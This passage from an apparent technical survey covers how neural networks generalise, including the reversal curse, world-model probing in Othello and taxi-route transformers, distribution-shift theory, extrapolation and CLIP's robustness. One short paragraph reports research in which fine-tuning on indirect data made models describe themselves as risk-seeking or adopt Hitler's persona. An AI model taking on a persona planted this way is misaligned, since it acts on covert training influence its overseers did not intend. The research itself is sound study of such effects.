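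Another approach hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the model to restore them, so "Alice" is sometimes the target. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) confirm in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that this helps, but only if training makes the missing name a target. They found little evidence inside the models of a single stored fact that works in both directions. Instead, the models seem to store the fact twice, once for each direction.

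### The same fact in the prompt

The reversal curse mostly disappears when the fact is in the prompt. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave a language model the same invented facts either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. On Berglund's reversal data, the model answered almost perfectly when the facts were in the prompt but almost always failed after fine-tuning. Simple logical deductions also tended to work better with the facts in the prompt. Fine-tuning did sometimes generalise to reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

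Attention probably explains this. If the prompt contains "Alice's husband is Bob", the model can search it for "Bob" and pick up the name nearby. It learned to do this in pretraining for any pair of names, in either order. Fine-tuning on that sentence instead changes the weights that predict "Bob" after "Alice's husband is", so the model stores the fact only in the form it was given.

Lampinen and colleagues used this difference by having a model read the training documents in context and write down what followed from them, including reversals. Adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data improved generalisation, but the method can only help with later questions if someone generates the relevant inferences in advance.

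### Inferring what no document states

Fine-tuned models can nevertheless draw some conclusions that appear in none of their training documents. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT models on the distances between known cities and one identified only by a code. No document named the unknown city, yet the models could say that it was Paris and answer questions about it, such as which country it was in. Other models, trained only on individual input-output pairs from a function, could describe the function in words or compute its inverse. The models did this without examples in the prompt or written reasoning steps, but not reliably, especially when the models were smaller or the functions were complex.

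One distance places the unknown city on a circle around a known one, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third rules out one of them. A gradient step can combine these clues because each changes how the model represents the same code. The model already has a representation of Paris that predicts all the distances, so moving the code's representation towards it lowers the loss on every document. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and it would also account for the contrast with the reversal curse, since here the code is part of the input both in training and in the later questions.

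Later experiments found that models make similar inferences about their own behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose risky options, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although the training data never described them that way. Similarly, a model trained on 90 harmless facts about Hitler combined them and adopted his persona. As with ordinary facts, whether a model uses such a conclusion can depend on the prompt.

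### A rule and its exceptions

Most real data contain both rules and arbitrary facts. English verbs, for example, mostly form the past tense with "-ed", but "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, *Physical Review X*, 2026) introduces a model of this mixture that is simple enough to solve mathematically.

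Each input x is a list of d random numbers. Most labels follow a hidden rule, the sign of w · x for some fixed w, but a share ε are random and represent facts. Nothing in the data marks which labels are random. The network must apply the rule to new inputs and return the stored label for every fact. Nothing distinguishes a fact from a labelling error either, so a network that succeeds will also memorise mistakes in its data.

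A linear model cannot do well at both tasks. If it finds w exactly, it gets half the facts wrong, because their labels have nothing to do with w. Farné and colleagues then studied kernel machines, the kind of model in Domingos's theorem. For many common kernels, the results for large d are the same as for

K(ρ) = Rρ + Fρ²

Here ρ is the overlap between two inputs. It is 1 if they are identical and about 1/√d if they are unrelated, so with d = 10,000 it is about 0.01. For unrelated inputs, the F term shrinks to about F/10,000 and the R term to about R/100. The R term lets many examples contribute to the rule, and the F term stores a correction for each fact while hardly affecting other inputs.

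With a squared-error loss, the network can memorise every fact and still learn the rule as well as any such kernel can, provided that

F/R = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1

The ratio is 0.94 when a tenth of the labels are facts and 5.3 when half are. If F is larger than this, the network stores all the facts but learns the rule less well. If F is smaller, regularisation can compensate so that the network learns the rule just as well, but it then forgets some of the facts. With ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 examples per input dimension, the best kernels get 20.8% of new inputs wrong, close to the 20.1% minimum for any learner.

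Kernels fall further behind the best possible learner as data accumulate, because they need four times as many examples to halve their error, while the best possible learner needs only twice as many. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a network can match that faster rate while still memorising the facts. Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* gives conditions under which a transformer that learns its own features can combine exact memorisation with the best possible rule learning.

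Farné and colleagues also tested photographs, where the rule was to tell cats from dogs and the facts were 1,228 pictures of cars with random labels. With fixed random features, the model that classified new cats and dogs best got many of the car labels wrong, but with features learned by a four-layer network, the best model gave every car its assigned label. The theory does not yet explain how training produces such features. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* reports that two-layer networks trained on modular arithmetic with many wrong labels still form the rule internally, although fitting those labels suppresses it in their answers.

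All these memory tests use the exact input from training, which is much easier to answer than a reworded question. In the formula for K, a rewording with an overlap of 0.5 would receive only a quarter of the correction stored for the original.

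## Whether predicting data yields a model of the world behind it

A network has a world model if it represents the states and rules behind its data and uses them to make predictions. A network can store many facts and apply many rules without representing the situation its data describe, such as the board behind a list of moves.

Good predictions alone do not prove that a network has a model of the world behind its data. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every position in tic-tac-toe without modelling the game. Researchers get stronger evidence by reading the state of that world from the network's internal values, by editing those values to see whether the predictions change accordingly, and by teaching the network a new task that depends on the state.

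To read a state from a network's activations, researchers train a small classifier called a probe. The probe has to be simple, or it might compute the state itself. The same kind of probe should also fail on the raw input. For example, a planet's velocity is roughly the difference between two successive positions divided by the time between them, so finding the velocity inside a network that receives both positions proves little.

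### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given as a list of squares, such as "A4", with no board or rules. The trained network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation does not explain this low error rate, because it was still 0.02% on unseen games when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

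A probe with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained transformer. The researchers then edited the network's internal values until the probe classified a disc as the opposite colour, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, so the network does use its representation of the board to predict moves.

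Linear probes had failed, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. If we write ownership and turn as +1 or −1, the colour is their product, which no weighted sum of the two can compute. When the researchers trained a linear probe to predict "mine" and "yours" instead, it classified 99.6% of squares correctly. A probe can therefore fail simply because the researcher chose the wrong variable.

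They also found that late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Most empty squares may be legal at that stage of the game, so simpler cues could be enough to predict the moves. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, which suggests that it uses both the board and shortcuts. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, recovered the board from seven language models trained on the game, with up to 99% accuracy.

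### Places and dates in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Llama-2, a family of language models, represents where places are. They gave the models the names of nearly 40,000 places and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. On places not used to fit it, the probe for the largest model reached an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Other probes on the same model reached 0.84 for the year historical figures died, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City.

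A probe can add geographic information that the model lacks. If the model records only which country a place is in, the probe can learn to output a latitude of 46 degrees north for France and 36 for Japan, which puts every French town in the middle of France. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries when fitting the probe. Its error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where random guessing would give 0.5. The probe generally placed the missing countries in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence that the model itself represents space.

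Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied the same method to static word vectors, which summarise the words each word tends to appear with. No network processes the name, and a name of several words is represented by the average of their vectors. These vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. Vectors for Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places or people with the same name, did as well as the smallest Llama-2 model on years of death. Most of the language models' advantage over word vectors came from getting the country or century right.

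*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why this works. How often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places, and the paper proves that such statistics produce maps and timelines in simple word-vector models. Text therefore contains a rough map of the world, but finding one in a language model does not show that the model learned more than these associations. Evidence from editing the model's internals would be more convincing. Gurnee and Tegmark report some evidence of this kind for individual neurons, but Barenholtz's comparison provides none.

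### A street map from taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

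The researchers then tested whether the models treat an intersection as the same place however the taxi got there. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model should allow the same continuations after both. The random-walk model did so in about half of cases, and the other models did so in 10% or fewer.

The researchers also drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes. It contained impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that led east, and others that would have to pass above the streets in between. When they inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors could not explain the distortion.

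In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of the same models and found an accurate map in the one trained on random walks. They then replaced the model's signal for the taxi's current intersection with the signal for an intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections tested, the model made the correct turn from the new position in more than half of the trials.

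| Training routes | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Valid routes with 1% random detours | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 17.1% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 99% | 74% |

The random-walk model makes illegal turns because it loses track of its position. It stores about 4,500 intersections in a small part of its internal space, so their signals overlap. In Vafa's map test, rides typically began 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training. Late in these longer rides, the signal for the true position can become so weak that the model acts as if it were somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. This only partly repaired the model's navigation, as success in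 a harsh detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

Vafa's conclusion still holds for the other two models, whose maps are poor. The random-walk model had the most training data, about three times as many routes as the same-sized model trained with altered distances. But the variety of routes probably matters too, since random walks include turns that no sensible route would take.

A different training objective can also improve the map. Teoh, Tomar and Ahn (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. This favors compressing the route so far into a state that follows consistent rules. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two small random-walk models, the extra objective raised the share of street connections they could decode from 82% to 95%, but hardly changed success under detours.

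### Testing what a model learns next

A model might represent a state but not rely on it when learning something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this with an inductive-bias probe, which works as follows:

1. Choose a possible world model, which assigns a state to every input.
2. Create many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state, for example by giving each state a random label of 0 or 1.
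3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' predictions on new inputs. Inputs with the same state should get the same label, and inputs with different states should often get different ones.
5. If the states are continuous, compare the predictions with those of an "oracle", a model that receives the true state.

Suppose a counter moves along a row of five squares, starting on the first. "Right" and "right, right, left" both leave it on the second square, so each fine-tuned copy should give both sequences the same label. A transformer pretrained on such sequences always predicted legal moves, but it scored only 0.48 for treating identical states alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

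On Othello, pretraining did not help the transformer. It scored 0.70 and 0.62, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for one that learned the new tasks from random weights. The pretrained models tended to give the same label to different boards with the same legal moves, since telling such boards apart matters little for predicting the next move. A network can thus contain a representation of the board that researchers can decode and edit, without using it as the basis for new tasks.

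### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' main example was planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. A state here consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. In the inductive-bias probe, the model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

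They also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this as

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of planet and sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test on 10,000 solar systems, the researchers searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They found a different one for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)). An oracle that received the true state led to Newton's law every time.

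The data may explain part of the failure. The relative motion of a planet and its sun depends on the sum of their masses, and nearly all of that mass is the sun's. The orbit therefore contains very little information about the planet's mass, which the force formula requires. But this does not explain why three of the five formulas left out distance.

### What it took to recover the force

In Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, a general-purpose transformer did come to represent gravitational force after three changes to its training:

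- **Continuous coordinates.** Vafa's model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated starting representations, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. Using the coordinates directly supplied this geometry.
- **Noise in the earlier positions.** With continuous coordinates, small errors grew until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Training on slightly wrong positions taught the network to cope with its own errors.
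- **A context of two positions.** This supplied the knowledge that the next position depends only on the current state of motion, not on the longer history.

The effect of the short context follows from the equation of motion. Let r(t) be the planet's position relative to the sun, M the sun's mass and Δt the time between observations. For small Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (Δt)² GM r(t)/|r(t)|³

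The last term is the effect of gravity, and a network given only two positions has to compute it. Linear probes recovered the force from this network with an R² of about 0.999, compared with roughly 0.9 for a network given 100 positions. In the 100-position network, they instead recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. That network had learned something like Kepler's description of orbits. It also predicted positions more accurately than the two-position network, so training for accuracy alone favours the ellipse on these data.

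The equation also weakens the evidence from the probes. The gravity term is approximately a weighted sum of the two inputs and the output, so a probe can easily read it from almost any network that predicts well from two positions. All the simulations used the same value of GM, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat Vafa's fine-tuning test. Their result shows that the network represents the force, but not that it would use the force in a new task.

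Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work by Pablo Lemos and colleagues, who recovered Newton's law from orbital data in 2023. Lemos's team used a modified graph network, which represents objects and the relations between them. In both cases, researchers who already knew the law chose a design suited to it.

### Arithmetic from partial heuristics

A network can also produce correct answers by combining many rough rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic this way, using a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons raise the probability of answers in a certain range or with a certain pattern of digits. For 47 + 36, one neuron might raise the probability of answers from 75 to 90, and another that of answers ending in 3. Only 83 fits both, so the two neurons together can favour the correct answer although neither computes the sum.

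A network that adds up partial evidence can still be using a general method. The network that learned modular addition also summed several scores, but each came from the same trigonometric formula and worked for every pair of numbers. A heuristic about a range covers only some cases, so a collection of them is reliable only where enough apply. Other researchers have described the Othello network as a bag of heuristics too. That description and the editing results can both be right, since a network can use a world model for some of its predictions and heuristics for the rest.

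### Physical laws in generated video

Video models learn from recordings of the physical world, and some researchers see them as potential simulators of it. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says that Google's Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing downstairs in a way consistent with gravity and momentum. A survey, *World Models* (2026), concludes that these models capture regularities that usually accompany physical behaviour, such as objects falling, but do not enforce physical laws.

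Benchmarks mostly look for visible violations. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five requirements:

- Objects do not start moving without a force.
- Solid objects do not deform or distort irregularly.
- Liquids flow naturally.
- Objects do not pass through one another.
- Objects do not float in defiance of gravity.

These checks resemble the test of legal moves in Othello, and a model can pass them using the wrong physical law. A dropped ball falls about 4.9 metres in the first second, but few viewers would object if it fell 4 metres. The prompt can also supply the answer. As *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes, an apple may fall in a video because the model has learned the dynamics or because the prompt described it falling. A more informative test would vary the height or the strength of gravity and measure the motion.

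### When a world model is necessary

In their taxi study, Vafa and colleagues proved that, for a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, a model that predicts perfectly has fully recovered the rules. Perfect prediction here means that after every valid sequence, the model gives positive probability to exactly the legal next tokens. Near-perfect prediction guarantees much less. In a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the grid is full, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

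*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) treats learning a world model as recovering the hidden variables that generate the data. As in the earlier example of size and brightness, the observations alone do not determine these variables. In the paper's analysis, recovering them depends on a bias towards low complexity, the training tasks and the architecture. In the size and brightness example, a network that stores the mixtures a and b has to compute (a − b)/√2 whenever a task depends on brightness, but a network that stores brightness directly can skip that step. A preference for simple computations therefore favours storing brightness as more such tasks are added.

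The requirement is stronger for agents that pursue goals. *General agents contain world models* proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from its behaviour. As in the earlier bet on a patient's recovery, the point where the agent changes its choice reveals a probability. If a door opens with probability p at each push, and the agent can aim for either at most k openings in 100 pushes or more than k, a capable agent switches from the second goal to the first as k rises past roughly 100p. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot see the full state of their environment.

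These theorems do not cover a taxi model trained only to continue shortest routes. It can have a low loss without learning the streets that those routes rarely use, and this matters only when a detour uses them.

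## How distribution shift and data coverage limit performance

A detour is a distribution shift for a taxi model trained on shortest routes, because the training data doesn't cover detours. How much a shift harms performance depends on what has changed.

### New inputs, new frequencies and new rules

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used by someone else. The new user may receive email about subjects absent from the group's email but agree with the group about what counts as spam. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule stays the same. The proportion of spam may also change, which is label shift. Or the new user may consider some newsletters spam that the group wanted to read, which changes the rule itself.

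Label shift can mislead a network even when spam and ordinary email look exactly as before. Suppose a phrase occurs in 80% of spam and 20% of other email. If half of all email is spam, a message with the phrase is spam with a probability of 80%. If only 1% of email is spam, the probability is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 4%

Anyone who knows the new proportion can correct the network's probabilities this way without retraining. No such simple correction exists for inputs unlike any in the training data. When the rule changes, some of the old labels become wrong.

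### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David and colleagues proved limits on how much a shift can raise a classifier's error. Call the training distribution the source and the later one the target. Apart from a sampling term that shrinks as more inputs are collected, their main bound is

target error ≤ source error + D + λ

D is the largest change from source to target in how often two rules disagree, taken over all pairs of rules the learner could choose. λ is the smallest sum of source and target error rates that any one of these rules achieves.

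Suppose the source emits the six labelled three-bit strings equally often, the target emits all eight equally often, and the right answer is always the third bit. A network that reverses the third bit when the first two bits are both 1 disagrees with the correct rule on none of the source strings but on a quarter of the target strings. No other pair of rules has a disagreement rate that differs more between the two distributions, so D = 1/4. The correct rule has no error on either distribution, so λ = 0. The bound therefore allows a target error of up to 1/4, which is the network's actual target error.

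Researchers can estimate D from unlabelled inputs by testing how well a classifier can tell source inputs from target inputs. For large networks this estimate is often useless, because a network that can fit random labels can also separate almost any two sets of images. D is then close to 1, and the bound does not rule out any error rate. λ is also difficult to estimate because it depends on the correct labels in the target.

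### What unlabelled inputs cannot settle

Engineers often have many target inputs but no labels for them. They can use these inputs to reweight the training data, giving more weight to examples whose inputs resemble those common in the target. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that reweighting can greatly improve performance in one task and badly hurt it in another, even though the learner receives the same data in both.

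Suppose 90% of the training emails are receipts, which people want, and 10% are adverts, which they don't. A new user gets 10% adverts and 90% newsletters, which never occur in the training data. The filter is so simple that it can only keep all email or block all of it. Ordinary training makes it keep everything, since most training emails are wanted. Reweighting gives the receipts zero weight, because the new user gets none, and so makes the filter block everything.

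| Training method | Error if the user dislikes newsletters | Error if the user wants newsletters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (keep everything) | 100% | 10% |
| Reweighted (block everything) | 0% | 90% |

Both users receive the same email, so no amount of unlabelled email can show which column applies. A more flexible filter would get the adverts right but would still have to guess about newsletters. The theorem covers every algorithm that has no target labels. Even if the correct label for each input never changes, a guarantee of success requires that the inputs be similar and that some available rule do well on both distributions.

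A popular method trains neural networks to represent source and target inputs so similarly that a classifier cannot tell them apart. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed a case in which the representations match perfectly and the source error is low, but the network still fails on the target. For instance, a network could represent sketches of cats like photographs of dogs and sketches of dogs like photographs of cats. The representations would match overall, but every sketch would get the wrong label.

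Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, describe settings in which unlabelled inputs provably help and can replace most of the labelled data. These settings need strong assumptions about how source and target are related. In the email example, a single labelled newsletter would be enough.

### Straight lines outside the data

The bound doesn't determine what a network will do with an input far from its training data. That depends largely on the network's architecture. The most common hidden unit, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Plotted against a single input, its output is flat on one side of some point and a sloping line on the other. The output of a network of these units is therefore a series of connected straight segments.

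Suppose a network learns x² from examples between −1 and 1, using straight pieces that meet at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, its output rises from 0.25 to 1, a slope of 1.5. Nothing in the training data makes the output bend again beyond 1, so it continues at that slope.

| x | x² | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 14.5 |

Any ReLU network has a finite number of bends, so its output eventually becomes linear in every direction. Xu, Zhang and colleagues proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) that this happens quickly in very wide two-layer networks trained by gradient descent. In their experiments, which included deeper networks, straight lines fitted the predictions just outside the data with an R² above 0.99. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

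The networks did extrapolate linear functions, provided that the training data covered every direction from the origin. For example, suppose a small network computes a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x), with a and b starting at zero, and is trained to return x. If all the training examples are positive, max(0, −x) is always 0, so b never changes and the network outputs 0 for x = −3. Adding one negative example fixes this. Xu and colleagues suggest that incidental correlations cause a similar problem. If the training images show camels only in deserts, they leave out some combinations of features, and a network may extrapolate incorrectly to those combinations.

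Networks with other kinds of hidden unit behave differently outside the data. Two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer ones did not. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) tested GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and found that a GELU network's output diverged on both sides. A single GELU unit levels off on one side, but the network presumably diverged on both because it contains units facing both ways.

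Designers can also build the non-linear part of a task into the network. In a shortest-path problem, the distance to a town is found by adding the distance to each neighbouring town to the length of the road from there, then taking the smallest sum. If the architecture takes the minimum, the trained part only has to add, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that graph networks designed this way worked on larger graphs and longer roads than any in training. As with Marcus's copying network, the designer supplies part of the rule.

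### When every new image is an extrapolation

With one input variable, it is easy to tell whether a new value lies between the training examples or beyond them. With more variables, the usual criterion is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the examples. For three points in a plane, the hull is the triangle they form. By this criterion, a prediction is an interpolation if its input lies inside the hull and an extrapolation if it lies outside.

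Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that networks almost never interpolate in this sense. If points are drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, a new point probably lies outside the convex hull of the earlier points unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points, and even the small images in CIFAR-10 have 3,072 dimensions.

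The same problem arises in a network's internal representation of images. A trained network represents each ImageNet picture with 512 numbers. When Balestriero and colleagues used 30 of those numbers, only about 1% of test pictures fell inside the convex hull of a million training pictures, compared with about 90% when they used ten.

Image classifiers are nevertheless accurate on ordinary test pictures, so being outside the hull cannot by itself explain failure. A picture may be outside because it is slightly more extreme than the training pictures in one direction out of thousands. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that all test images lie outside the hull but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited". The extent matters greatly for the network that learned x², whose error is about 0.005 at x = 1.01 and 85.5 at x = 10, although both inputs are extrapolations.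 A useful account of coverage has to include how far an input lies from the data, in which direction, and how the correct rule behaves there.

### Accuracy on original and shifted test sets

Researchers can't write down the correct rule for classifying photographs, so they test trained models on new collections. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on the original test data with their accuracy on shifted data. The shifted data included recreated versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images from later years, and wildlife photographs from new cameras.

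In many cases the two accuracies lay almost on a straight line after the researchers stretched both scales near 0% and 100%. The fit had an R² of 0.996 for a recreated ImageNet test set and 0.984 for the satellite images. On recreated CIFAR-10 images, older methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line as deep networks. The line predicts shifted accuracy well, but the two accuracies still differ, and a typical ImageNet model lost about 12 percentage points on the recreated test set.

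This pattern has been observed for some shifts, but it has exceptions and may not hold for a new one. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue samples from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases in which models that do better on the original data do worse after the shift. This would happen, for example, if a model gained accuracy by relying on one hospital's staining method.

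### Where CLIP's robustness came from

In 2021, CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, lost only about 6 points of accuracy on the recreated ImageNet test, while ordinary models with the same original accuracy lost about 12. Researchers call this kind of advantage effective robustness.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness to distribution shift: the number of training images, their distribution, language in training, language in testing, and the loss function. To isolate the effect of language in training, they found the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. Training on those captions gave no more robustness than training on class labels for the same pictures. The researchers traced CLIP's advantage almost entirely to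 its more diverse training distribution.

This left open whether diverse photographs had taught CLIP to recognise objects in any style, or whether its data already contained the styles in the tests. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) separated photographs from renditions, such as sketches and paintings, in a large set of web images, and found that at least 8% were renditions. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained one CLIP model on 57 million photographs and another on the same number of images, with 16 million of the photographs replaced by renditions.

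| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs and renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Most of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles therefore came from training on examples of those styles. The photographs also helped somewhat, because models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

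*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that models trained on web data have probably encountered most of the domains in existing tests, so it evaluates CLIP on 33 datasets chosen to range from familiar to unfamiliar. A high score on sketches is weak evidence of generalisation to new styles unless one knows how many sketches the model was trained on.

### The number of examples per concept

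Coverage also varies within a training set. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five collections of captioned images, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀(number of examples)

If going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a bird species raises accuracy by ten points, the next ten points take another 9,000 examples, and the ten after that another 90,000. More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets.

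Common concepts also tend to have more training images that resemble the test images. To check whether this explained the trend, the researchers trained a model without the 50 million images most similar to the test images. Accuracy fell, but the logarithmic trend remained, and it also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images. On a new test of 290 rare concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, though larger models narrowed the gap. The researchers did not vary the frequency of individual concepts while holding everything else fixed, so some of that gap may reflect the difficulty of telling similar species apart.

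Two studies extended the finding to combinations of concepts. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) showed that how often individual objects occur in the training data predicts how well CLIP recognises them together. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that accuracy also depends on how much more often two concepts occur together than they would by chance. On synthetic images, this measure had a correlation of 0.99 with CLIP's accuracy, which differed by 18 points between rare and common pairings. Using larger models brought little improvement.

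A similar pattern appears in language models. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. The more often the two names occurred together in the training text, the closer the model's representation of the relation was to a single linear operation on the first name. This closeness had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the names occurred together, and 0.66 with how often the first name occurred. A model with 7 billion weights needed far fewer joint occurrences to form a linear representation than one with 1 billion, so the number of examples required varies between models.

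### Special training methods

Many researchers have tried to make networks more robust with the same data. In domain generalisation, a network trains on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and must then handle a new one. Some methods force the network to represent all the domains alike. Others train it to cope with domains held back from the rest of training, alter the images to add variety, or penalise solutions that work better on one domain than another.

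Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared methods for helping networks perform well on new domains, using seven datasets under the same conditions. Carefully tuned ordinary training, which minimizes average error, did as well as the best of them. The results depended heavily on how researchers chose the settings. Choosing the settings that score best on the new domain uses information that the network is supposed to lack. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites the 2020 finding as the reason for a similar comparison of methods that combine several kinds of input.

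The theorems make the weak gains less surprising. If camels appear in deserts in every training domain, no method can learn from the labels alone that the desert is irrelevant. A special method may even harm a pretrained model. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* warns that forcing such a model to represent all domains alike could erase useful features it has learned.

### Shift tests that stay within the training range

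A test of how well a model generalizes beyond its training data may be easier than it sounds. In materials science, researchers often leave all compounds containing one element out of training, then predict the properties of those compounds. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests of this kind in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. On one large database, leaving out one element at a time, a graph network predicted formation energy with an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements. A much simpler method based on decision trees reached that score for 68%.

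The left-out compounds were more similar to the training data than they seemed. Most of the models describe an element by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so an unseen element's properties fall between those of familiar ones. A language model that received each element only as a symbol did worst on most of these tests. Li and colleagues then measured how densely the training data surrounded each test compound in the models' representations. When they left out magnesium, 76% of its compounds lay in well-covered regions, but when they left out oxygen, only 13% of its compounds did. Predictions had an R² above 0.9 for that 13% and near zero for the other oxygen compounds.

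Li and colleagues judged coverage by projecting the representations onto two-dimensional maps. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that such maps make extrapolation look like interpolation. Still, the maps separated good predictions from bad ones on average, though not reliably for individual compounds.

The review *Generative and multimodal AI for materials prediction and design* (2026) says that groups of materials held out on expert advice can still overlap heavily with the training data. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) held out groups defined by composition or crystal structure in 264 settings. The networks predicted the held-out group less accurately than familiar materials in only 153 settings.

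### Which added data help

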